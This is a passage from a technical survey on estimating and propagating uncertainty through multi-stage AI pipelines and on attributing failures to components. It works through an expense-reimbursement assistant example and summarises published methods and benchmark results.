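The 63% applies only to variance. Entropy splits in the same way, into the average entropy of the decision when the amount is fixed and the mutual information between the amount and the decision. Here the total is 0.680 nats, of which 0.355 (52%) comes from the reader. Anyone who attributes most of the uncertainty to one component should therefore specify the measure.

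### Resampling the upstream component

Developers rarely know all the probabilities in the table, but they can estimate the two variances by sampling:

1. Run the reader several times on the same photograph, with random sampling turned on, and keep every reading.
2. Run the language model several times on each reading, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. For each reading, calculate p, the share of runs that approve the claim.
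4. Average p(1 − p) over the readings to get the own variance.
5. Calculate the variance of p between readings to get the propagated variance.

Suppose six of ten readings are €700 and four are €100, and the language model approves in one of ten runs for each €700 reading and in nine of ten for each €100 reading. Steps 4 and 5 then give 0.09 and 0.1536, as before.

Using too few runs distorts the split between a component's own variance and the propagated variance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the same law to benchmarks, where an agent's results vary both between runs of one task and between tasks. A share estimated from N runs has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)/N, where ρ is the true probability. With five runs per reading, that is 0.09/5 = 0.018 in the hotel example. On average, step 4 underestimates the component's own variance by this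 amount, and step 5 overestimates the propagated variance by the same amount. Developers can correct for this error or reduce it by using more runs.

The full procedure takes 100 runs of the language model. If the reader outputs its probabilities, 20 runs are enough, with ten for each of the two amounts and the results weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (Péron, Calafiura and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a chain of neural networks that reconstructs particle paths in a physics detector. One network, the filter, scores possible connections between the points where particles hit the detector, and the pipeline drops any that score below 0.05. A second network scores the remaining connections, and an algorithm with fixed rules joins them into tracks.

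These networks normally give the same output every time they run on the same input, so Péron and colleagues used *Monte Carlo dropout*, which turns off a random part of a network on each run. To measure the propagated uncertainty, they ran the filter 100 times with dropout and passed each result to the second network, which ran without dropout. To measure the second network's own uncertainty, they used dropout only in that network. The two uncertainties were roughly equal.

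The doubt had little effect on the overall result. The pipeline reconstructed about 94.4% of the particles, and this share varied by only about 0.05% between runs. The share is an average over tens of thousands of particles, so errors on individual tracks can cancel out. Its small variation therefore doesn't mean each track is certain. The method also leaves out part of the filter's effect. If the filter keeps a connection in 47 of 100 runs, the calculation for that connection uses only those 47 scores.

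In their theoretical section, Péron and colleagues swap the usual labels for the law's two terms, calling the variance between averages "intrinsic", although their experiment measures propagation in the usual way. The usual labels fit their own last stage better because it follows fixed rules. Its output doesn't vary for a fixed input, so all its uncertainty comes from the variance between averages.

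### Varying the searches

A retriever usually returns the same documents for the same query, so rerunning it alone reveals nothing. R²C, the 2026 method by Soudani and colleagues for systems that search repeatedly, changes what the retriever receives. The system first answers the question normally. It then makes ten more runs, each of which follows the original up to a certain step and makes one of three changes there:

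- *Query paraphrasing* rewords the search query but keeps the reasoning behind it.
- *Critical rethinking* treats the information found so far as unhelpful or misleading and writes a new query.
- *Answer validation* summarizes the documents and checks whether they support the answer and whether it answers the question. If not, the system searches again.

The method picks both the change and the step at random, except that answer validation always comes at the end. After the change, the run continues normally and may reach a different answer. The confidence score is the share of the ten new answers that match the original.

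Soudani and colleagues tested R²C on five search systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, with 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and Musique, whose questions require several facts. They compared it with other ways of generating the ten runs.

| How the new runs differ from the original | Different documents retrieved per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, new final step | 5.8 | 0.706 |
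| New run from the beginning | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| Restart from a random step | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| R²C | 24.7 | 0.820 |

The best measure outside this group, the probability of "True", averaged 0.767. The results in the table are consistent with the idea that keeping the documents fixed hides the retriever's uncertainty. But R²C also varies the reasoning more, so the change in documents may not explain the whole gain. In one of the 15 combinations of system and question set, keeping the documents fixed scored higher than R²C (0.813 against 0.758).

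R²C also had the highest average with two other language models, Gemma 2 9B (0.809, compared with 0.772 for the next best method) and GPT-4o-mini (0.835, compared with 0.742). It reached about 0.77 with three extra runs, while the other methods needed ten to match that. Systems that used R²C's scores to decide whether to answer or abstain chose correctly in 80.3% of cases, compared with 75.4% for the next best method.

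The score measures how easily an answer changes under three deliberate disturbances. It doesn't estimate how often the retriever fails, because the disturbances are not a random sample of the retriever's possible errors. Critical rethinking may also cause the model to abandon a correct answer. The method gives a single total, so a low score doesn't show whether the documents or the reasoning caused the disagreement.

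### Combining uncertainty over many steps

An agent may take ten steps before it answers, and its confidence in the last step can be high even if an early search was little more than a guess. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties of all the steps:

U = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² )

N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i calculated from its token probabilities, and Wᵢ is a weight for how far the agent seems to have strayed. To set the weights, a small language model measures how well each step relates to the question and the agent's action to what it then observed. A second model, trained on hand-labeled examples, uses these measurements to estimate whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.

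The weight matters because a poor search result can change it even when the agent writes its next step with confidence. The table compares the full method against equal weighting and against the best single-step measure for each model.

| Questions | Model | Best single-step measure | All steps, equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
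| | GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.669 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.638 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

The figures are AUROC values. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps. The weights made the largest difference on StrategyQA, though that test had only 229 questions. The weights slightly worsened GPT-4o's result on HotpotQA.

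The formula is an average, so a long chain can hide one bad step. With equal weights, one step with an uncertainty of 0.9 and three with 0.1 give a total of 0.46. With fifteen steps at 0.1 instead of three, the total falls to 0.24, although the bad step may still ruin the answer. The method also needs the hand-labeled examples, and Zhao and colleagues note that errors in the step scores carry over into the total.

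*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the entropy version of the split. The uncertainty of a step has an *intrinsic* part, which remains when the earlier decisions are fixed, and an *extrinsic* part, which comes from not knowing which earlier decisions the agent will make. Measuring the extrinsic part directly would mean following every possible sequence of decisions, of which there are 100,000 if the agent has ten options at each of five steps.

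UProp samples ten options at each step, follows only one of them, and repeats the whole run ten times, so a five-step task requires 500 sampled decisions. UProp estimates the extrinsic part of the uncertainty from how much the options at earlier steps differed from the one the agent followed. If all ten search queries are the same, they add nothing to the uncertainty of later steps.

Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven other measures averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the extrinsic part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044–0.067, depending on the model. Removing the intrinsic part lowered it less for four of the five models.

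A weakness of UProp is that it compares the text of earlier options without checking whether they lead to different later decisions. In the hotel example, it would count a choice between €700 and €900 as inherited uncertainty even if the assistant rejects both, and it would count two wordings of the same search as a disagreement. Duan and colleagues also assume that the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions. The method therefore measures the agent's doubt about its own earlier choices, but not doubt about whether a tool's result is correct.

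### Adding terms for pictures and documents

In *FUSE*, Zhang and Carlone (2026) add a term based on the image encoder to the uncertainty estimate for a language model that receives pictures. They train a small statistical model that turns CLIP's vectors for the picture and the question into probability distributions. Wide distributions suggest an ambiguous input. They use 500 questions with known answers to fit a first estimate of the uncertainty, m₀, to the width of these distributions.

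The second source is the language model. It answers the question 50 times, and Zhang and Carlone calculate a second estimate, m₁, from how widely the answers' hidden states are spread. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

m = (w₀ × m₀ + w₁ × m₁) / (w₀ + w₁)

Each weight is larger when the corresponding estimate is more precise. The final score adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains in m.

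With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the method had AUROCs of 0.883, 0.761 and 0.796 on three sets of questions about pictures. The best alternative, which uses only the sampled answers and their probabilities, had 0.862, 0.750 and 0.773, so the gains were 0.011–0.023. The method's calibration error was also slightly lower, for example 0.037 compared with 0.042 on VQAv2.

Like any score that software computes from the encoder's output, the encoder term cannot flag a digit that the encoder dropped.

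*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) covers systems that receive both a picture and retrieved text. After the model has answered, the method recalculates the probability of each token in the same answer without the picture, without the documents and without either. A small trained model uses all four sets of probabilities to predict whether the answer is right. Its AUROC averaged 0.88, and its gain over earlier methods averaged 3.8%. Most of the gain remained with a different retriever, but applying the trained model to a different vision-language model gave mixed results.

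In the expense assistant, this comparison could show that a rejection depends on the photograph and not on the policy document. It would not show whether the photograph or the policy was correct.

### One threshold for all stages

Conformal prediction, which *URAG* applied to a single model's answers, can also be used on a chain. *Joint coverage* is then the probability that every stage's set of possible values contains the correct one. If the sets of three stages each contain it 90% of the time, joint coverage can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A standard fix, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error equally among the stages. To guarantee 90% joint coverage, each of the three stages must reach 96.7%, which often makes the sets larger than necessary.

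Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, replaces the separate thresholds with one. Each stage has a score sₖ that is high when the value fits the model's output poorly. All the scores are below a threshold q exactly when the largest one is:

s₁ ≤ q and s₂ ≤ q and … and s_K ≤ q ⇔ max(s₁, …, s_K) ≤ q

The method takes each calibration example's largest score across the stages and sets q so that about 90% of these maximums do not exceed it. With 1,000 examples, q is the 901st smallest maximum. For a new case, the set at each stage contains all values with scores up to q. The joint coverage is at least 90% on average, provided the new cases are *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no particular order.

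Kotte tested this on a chain that finds names in news sentences, matches them to encyclopedia entries and assigns each a type, such as person or place. For the other two rows, Kotte kept the thresholds from the news data.

| Data (target: 90%) | Separate thresholds | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Twitter | 64.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |

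These figures measure how often every stage was confident enough, not how often the chain was right. Kotte calculated the scores from the label or entry that each model ranked first, whether or not it was correct, so a wrong name with 99% confidence counts as "covered". The 100% on Twitter means that the system would have accepted every output, right or wrong. A guarantee about correctness requires calibration scores based on the correct values at every stage, which someone has to label.

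The guarantee also failed in one test on news, where coverage was 76.6% against a target of 80%. The calibration and test sentences were probably not exchangeable, even though both were news. For the name finder alone, separate calibration with a 90% target gave 86.0% coverage on the test sentences. When Kotte mixed the two groups of sentences and split them at random, coverage averaged 90.2%, as the theory predicts.

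Even a valid guarantee holds only on average across all cases. PASC's coverage was 82% on the 20% of news sentences where the name finder was least confident, and 100% on the rest. For the expense assistant, the guarantee could fail most often on the folded receipts.

### Doubt that the calculation misses

All these calculations depend on the probabilities that the upstream component assigns. In the hotel example, suppose the reader gives €700 a probability of 95% when 60% would be accurate. The calculated variance propagated from the reader falls from 0.1536 to 0.0304, and the reader's share of the total falls from 63% to 25%. The digit is no clearer, but the calculation now attributes most of the uncertainty to the language model. Developers should therefore check the reader's calibration on receipts with known amounts before they use its probabilities.

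Some components provide no distribution to sample from. The currency tool returns the same rate on every call, so resampling gives a propagated variance of zero even if the rate is a month old. Developers can supply the missing distribution from their own records, though the result will be only as accurate as those records. If the records show that 2% of the rates are out of date, the software can rerun the language model with typical old rates and give those runs a total weight of 2%.

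A component's calculated share of the variance also doesn't show whether that component caused a particular error. The reader may account for 63% of the variance on a claim that goes wrong because the language model misapplied the policy. Finding the cause requires a separate test.

Errors that every sample repeats are the hardest to include in the calculation. If the fold in the Zurich bill makes the reader output "36.00 CHF" in all ten samples, the readings don't vary, and the calculated uncertainty is as low as for a sharp receipt. The same happens when a document collection contains only last year's policy. More samples from the same source do not help, but a second photograph from another angle might, and so might a different reader, unless both readers learned to make the same mistake.

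## Finding the component that caused a failure

After the expense assistant makes a wrong decision, its developers need to know which component to repair. Finding that component is called *failure attribution*. The variance shares in the previous section cannot identify it, because they describe uncertainty before anyone knows the result.

The component that adds the most uncertainty to a decision may not be the one that caused the failure. In the example of the hotel bill whose first digit could be a 7 or a 1, the reader gave €700 a probability of only 60%, and its uncertainty accounted for 63% of the variance in the decision. Suppose the bill really was for €700. The retriever returned an old travel policy with a limit of €500 and a high match score, so the assistant rejected the claim, although the current policy allows €800. The reader's most probable amount was correct, and the error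 came from the retriever. A clearer photograph would have removed most of the uncertainty in the decision, but the assistant would still have rejected the claim.

### Defining a cause by correction

A component caused a failure if correcting its output and rerunning the later components would have made the final result right. In the hotel claim, the reader's output needs no correction. The retriever returned the old policy, and replacing it with the current one leads to approval, so the retriever caused the failure.

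"Correct" has to mean correct for the input that the component received. Otherwise the last component would count as the cause of every failure, since replacing its wrong decision with the right one always fixes the result. When the language model receives an amount of 45 dollars and a limit of 60, approval is its correct output, even if the bill was really for 86 francs.

Two errors can also combine. In the table below, the correct limit is 60 dollars, a franc is worth 1.25 dollars, and the assistant makes the wrong decision in every row.

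| True amount | Amount read | Limit retrieved | Decision | After correcting the reader | After correcting the retriever | After correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 francs | 36 francs | $60 | Approve | Right | Still wrong | Right |
| 36 francs | 46 francs | $50 | Reject | Right | Right | Right |
| 36 francs | 86 francs | $40 | Reject | Still wrong | Still wrong | Right |

In the first row, the reader alone caused the failure. In the second, correcting either component is enough to fix the failure, so both are causes. In the third, both components made errors and both must be corrected, so under the definition only the pair is a cause. Searching for a single faulty component means assuming that every failure is like the one in the first row.

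### Oracle substitution

*Oracle substitution* applies this definition to real runs:

1. Collect claims with a known right decision, and have people write down the correct amount and policy for each.
2. Run the system normally and save every artifact.
3. Replace one component's output with the correct one, and leave the outputs of earlier components unchanged.
4. Rerun all the later components.
5. Check whether the decision is now right, and calculate the accuracy over all claims.
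6. Repeat this for the other components and for combinations of them.

The method requires artifacts that people can correct. A person can write "86.00 CHF" but not the 576 vectors that an image encoder should have produced. Developers could give the language model a written description of the picture instead, but that changes the interface as well as the content.

The later components must also be safe to rerun, which rules out repeating a real payment. The rerun must start from the same state. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) replayed 94 recorded runs of a coding agent and could reproduce only 70 exactly. The other 24 printed values that changed from one run to the next.

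A correction can also seem to work by chance when the language model samples its words. If 30% of failed claims would succeed on an unchanged rerun, a useless correction will seem to work 30% of the time. Developers therefore need several reruns with the correction and several without it.

An early study, *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), applied the method to an image-captioning system with three components. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a simple statistical language model wrote 500 candidate captions from those words without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the best caption. Paid online workers corrected the components' outputs for 1,000 images and rated the resulting captions.

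| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that the detector was a better target for improvement than the reranker. The workers who corrected the reranker chose from its ten highest-ranked captions instead of writing ideal ones, so their corrections were limited to captions the reranker had received. For about a fifth of the images, none of those ten was satisfactory.

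A correction can also make the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the word "computer", which the detector had wrongly listed. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, and produced a caption about a person that was less accurate than the original. The detector had made an error, but by the causal definition that error did not cause the bad caption. Such effects are likely when developers have tuned later components to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes.

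### Dividing the gain between two components

Suppose oracle substitution gives these results for the expense assistant:

| Reader | Retriever | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As built | As built | 60% |
| Perfect | As built | 70% |
| As built | Perfect | 68% |
| Perfect | Perfect | 90% |

A perfect reader adds 10 points if the retriever stays as it is, but 22 points (90 − 68) if the retriever is already perfect. For the retriever, the gains are 8 and 20 points. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages each component's gain over all the orders in which developers could make the improvements:

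- reader: (10 + 22) / 2 = 16 points
- retriever: (8 + 20) / 2 = 14 points

The two values add up to the full gain of 30 points. The remaining 10% of claims go wrong even with a perfect reader and retriever, so their causes lie elsewhere, such as in the language model or the currency tool.

A Shapley value of 16 does not mean that the reader caused 16 of every 100 claims to fail. Assume that reruns are repeatable and that corrections never do harm. Let e be the number of claims per 100 that either correction would fix, and b the number that need both. The reader's correction alone fixes 10 claims and the retriever's alone fixes 8, with e claims counted in both figures. Together, the corrections fix 30:

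10 + 8 − e + b = 30, so b = 12 + e

At least 12 claims in 100 therefore need both corrections. The four accuracies don't determine the exact number, which could be from 12 (if e is 0) to 20 (if e is 8).

The Shapley value also does not distinguish between these kinds of claims. If a claim needs both corrections, each component adds 0 when improved first and 1 when improved second. If either correction would fix the claim, each adds 1 when improved first and 0 when improved second. The average is one half in both cases. For developers who can repair only one component, the relevant figures are the single gains of 10 and 8 points. If they have already decided to replace the retriever, the relevant gain for the reader is 22 points. All these figures assume perfect components, so a real upgrade would achieve only part of the gain.

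Each additional component doubles the number of combinations. Nushi and colleagues' table contains five of the eight combinations for three components, too few to calculate Shapley values.

*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the same division to an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components in an agent with an 8-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, tool use raised accuracy by an average of 17.7 points, while planning lowered it by 2.9. Reflection added an average of 0.4 points on HotpotQA and 6.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures compare having a component with not having it, so they don't show how much a better version would help. They also vary by task, so they can't serve as fixed ratings of the components.

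### Naming the faulty step from a log

Oracle substitution is expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and step at fault. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 58 come from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, and 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled for each task. Experts marked the *decisive error* in each log:

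decisive step = the earliest step i such that correcting step i makes the run succeed

This applies the causal definition to a single step and adds a rule for choosing among several causes. But the experts judged the effect of a correction by reading the log, without rerunning the system.

Early results were poor, especially for identifying the right step. In experiments from the benchmark's release, models named the right agent about half the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the reported step accuracies on the benchmark's two parts as 25.5% and 8.8%.

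More elaborate methods have raised these figures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first finds the step where the failure became visible. It then traces the information used in that step back to earlier ones, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidates, and a language model judges, without rerunning the system, which repair would have prevented the failure.

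Newer models reach similar step accuracy with a simple prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table combines their results with those of Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
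| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log in one prompt | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o, with Liao and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simple prompt | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, simple prompt | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

The last three rows are less precise than they look. The percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues used 28 logs from the hand-built system and 63 from the others, so one log changes a figure in the hand-built columns by 3.6 points.

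Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained *ASCon*, a small specialized model with fewer than 10 million parameters, to find the source of a failure. It represents a run as a network of steps and agents, and processes what came before each step separately from what came after. On TracerTraj runs not used in its training, ASCon identified the responsible agent in 81.0% of cases and the responsible step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, the figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%.

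On the Who&When logs, ASCon was more useful when its scores were given to another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the step that caused the failure in 22.3% of the logs on its own, and in 43.5% when its prompt included ASCon's scores. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent rose from 58.7% to 67.4%.

### Whether models encode the answer but do not state it

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether small models fail at this task because they lack the information or because they don't use it, the same distinction that arises with image details. They trained probes on the hidden states of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A probe estimated whether each step in a log was the labeled one, and the highest-scoring step became the prediction.

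Depending on the model, the probes identified the right step in 36.5–47.6% of logs from the generated systems, while the best of three prompts did so in 11.1–23.8%. On the hand-built system, the ranges were 17.9–28.6% for probes and 3.6–17.9% for prompts.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to make the models use this information. They identified *attention heads* (the units that compute attention weights) that tended to focus on the failing step, and other heads that strongly influenced the answer. Feeding the step picked out by the first group into the second raised step accuracy to 22.2–38.1% on the generated systems and 10.7–28.6% on the hand-built one.

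These results suggest that the models' answers leave out useful information, but the probes, unlike the prompts, were trained on labeled logs from the same benchmark, so they could pick up where in a log the experts usually placed the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the label as the main confounding factor in such tests, so it reports each score as a gain over a baseline that uses position alone. If experts marked the second step in 40% of logs, always answering "step 2" would be 40% accurate. Zheng and colleagues compared their probes only with prompts, so the share of the gain that comes from position is unknown.

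### Logs without the true input

Interface collapse affects logs too. A log that contains "36.00 CHF" but not the photograph cannot show whether the reader misread the Zurich bill.

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be reliably attributed from these logs. They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool records and descriptions of the systems. When a model received the complete log in one prompt, it named the right agent in 62% of cases and the right step in 28%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were 51% and 16%.

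An agent that could search the complete log did slightly better, with a step accuracy of 30.3%. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised this to 33.3%. In these experiments, the agent also had the correct final answer, which developers often lack when a deployed system fails. Without that answer, step accuracy with reruns was 27.6%. Missing inputs therefore explain part of the difficulty, but even with the complete log, the agent misidentified the responsible step in most cases.

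### Several repairs and disagreeing experts

Some failures can't be traced to one mistake by one agent. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the labels uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, one orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labeled step.

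GPT-5 named the labeled step in 53% of the 15 cases with clear labels but in only 7% of the 14 with uncertain labels. A low benchmark score can therefore reflect doubtful labels as well as a weak model.

Experts disagree even more when they are free to mark several steps. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026), three experts reviewed every step of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as contributing to the failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts received no guidance on what a correct strategy would look like, which probably increased the disagreement. The paper recommends ranking steps by how many reviewers mark them, instead of forcing a choice.

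Which component gets the blame also depends on how the cause of a failure is defined. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable, taking into account each component's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker. Under the definition in Who&When, the earlier agent is responsible, because correcting the invented fact would also have saved the run. In the expense assistant, a misread total could be blamed on the reader, or on the language model if it had been told to compare the total with the dish prices.

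Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by creating the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each with a known inserted error. *AgenTracer* (2025), the source of ASCon's training data, combines inserted errors with corrections of runs that failed naturally.

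An inserted error has a known location, but it may be easier to spot than a natural one. When the system is random, a change in the result is also weaker evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, since some successful runs would fail on a second attempt anyway.

### Testing an attribution by rerunning

The method of Ma and colleagues takes the step identified from a log as the cause of a failure and treats it as a hypothesis. It edits the orchestrator's plan or instructions at that step, keeps everything before it, and reruns the rest. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another, and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses. A successful rerun shows that the edit was enough to fix the result, but it doesn't prove that the original step was wrong, because a more detailed instruction can also help an agent work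 around a mistake made elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of each step without editing anything. They restarted a coding agent from different points in its own failed runs and recorded how often it succeeded. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the loss at that step is

Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose the chance of success is 60% at the start, 55% after the first step, 15% after the second and 0 after the third. The steps lower it by 5, 40 and 15 points, so the second accounts for two thirds of the total loss. This method can divide responsibility among several steps, and it doesn't require anyone to supply a correct output.

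The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, and the 47 failed runs required an average of 331 restarts each. Four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) also read the logs to find the first mistake. They named a step in 162 of their 188 answers and found no mistake in the other 26. In 66% of the answers that named a step, the measured chance of success did not fall at that step. Only seven answers named the step where it fell most.

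Small drops in the success rate are hard to measure, which may explain some of the mismatch. Shen and colleagues tested most of the named steps with about 16 restarts before and 16 after. With so few restarts, a true drop from 55% to 45% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. Even so, restarting the agent at the point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had named lowered it by 3–8 percentage points.

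Like resampling, restarts miss an error that the system makes every time, because the chance of success is already close to zero before the faulty step. If the receipt reader always turns the folded 86 into 36, oracle substitution would identify the reader as the cause immediately, but someone would first have to look at the bill and supply the 86.

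## Passing upstream doubt to the downstream model

Once developers know that the receipt reader causes many of the wrong decisions, they can either improve the reader or change what it passes on. A reader that outputs only "36.00 CHF" discards its doubt about the 3 at the interface (the interface collapse described earlier). Shi and colleagues propose an interface that passes on a pair instead:

Ψ(π) = (y*, z)

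Here π is the reader's probability distribution over possible amounts, y* is the amount it outputs, and z is a record of its doubt. The record is useful only if it changes what the system does next, for example by leading it to check the amount, ask for another photograph or decline to decide.

### What can travel with an artifact

The record can take several forms.

| Form | Example | What survives | What it requires | How it can fail |
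|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal warning | "A fold crosses the first digit" | The reason for the doubt, but not its size | A component that can write text | The wording is vague, or the same on every receipt |
| Calibrated score | 52% | The size of the doubt, but not its cause | Probabilities or repeated runs, and receipts with known amounts | The score is overconfident, or new receipts differ from the old ones |
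| Ranked alternatives | 36.00 (52%), 86.00 (48%) | The competing amounts | Access to the reader's other candidates | The true amount is not on the list, or the list is too long to be useful |
| Provenance and coverage | "Policy valid until December 2025", "page 1 of 2" | The origin of the artifact and what it leaves out | Records kept by ordinary software | The records are missing or wrong |
| Hidden-state vectors | Vectors from inside the reader | Potentially much of what the reader computed | The internals of both components, and training | People cannot read the vectors, and an update to either component can make them unusable |

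Provenance is the most useful form of information to pass downstream when an upstream component makes an error without signaling any uncertainty. The retriever might return last year's policy, or the currency tool an old exchange rate, with no sign of doubt, but an expiry date on the policy and a time stamp on the rate would reveal these errors. The correction for document support described earlier would miss the old policy.

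Ranked alternatives are more useful than a score when the next step depends on the amount, because they show whether the competing amounts would lead to different decisions.

### Alternatives from speech recognizers

Engineers have worked on this problem longest in speech recognition, where one component transcribes a recording and another acts on the transcript. As the recognizer works, it keeps several promising partial transcripts and extends each one. At the end, it can output the n highest-scoring transcripts, called an *n-best list*, instead of only the best one.

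A *word confusion network* arranges the alternatives by position. Each position has one or more candidate words, with probabilities that add up to one. If two words in a sentence each have three candidates, the network needs six entries to cover all the combinations, while an n-best list needs nine sentences. The network can also contain combinations that the recognizer never output as a whole sentence.

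A recognizer can also attach a confidence score to each word. The method in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) averages the probabilities of the word's tokens.

A language model can use the recognizer's alternatives in two ways. In *rescoring*, it helps choose one of them, and in *correction*, it writes a new version. Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), who use these terms in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, rate correction as less robust.

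Experiments from 2024 with language models that are now several generations old had mixed results. In *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote confusion networks as plain text with a bar between candidates, as in "how many total yards did denver game|gain". They asked models 4,800 spoken questions about written passages and counted the answers that exactly matched the correct one. The networks below include only candidates with a probability of at least 0.3.

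| Prompt | Best transcript only | Confusion network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no explanation of the bar | 36.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3.5, bar explained | – | 35.3% |
| GPT-3.5, bar explained and one worked example | 43.0% | 44.7% |
| BLOOMZ-3B, bar explained and one worked example | 27.1% | 24.3% |

Only the larger model benefited, and only when given an example. Its gain of 1.7 points was small but made up most of the possible improvement, since GPT-3.5 scored 45.1% when it received the most accurate transcript on the n-best list. On very noisy recordings, where the recognizer got more than about 70% of the words wrong, the best transcript alone worked better than the network.

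Training can teach a model to use such lists. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-7B decide whether a remark was meant for a voice assistant or for another person. Before training on the task, replacing the best transcript with eight scored alternatives made the model wrongly accept more remarks meant for people and wrongly reject more commands. After training, the alternatives reduced wrong acceptances from 16.4% to 2.3% of remarks meant for people, but increased wrong rejections from 12.6% to 18.6% of commands.

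This looks partly like a shift toward caution. A version with an adjustable threshold allows a fairer comparison. With the rate of wrongly rejected commands held at 10%, the eight alternatives lowered the rate of wrong acceptances from 11.4% to 8.3%.

Word confidences worked better as a filter than as part of the prompt. Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems*, used OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizers and let GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 correct a sentence only if its least certain word had a confidence below 0.7. With GPT-4, the *word error rate* (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) fell from 8.13% to 5.65% for the smallest Whisper model but rose from 2.78% to 3.21% for the largest, whose transcripts had few errors to correct.

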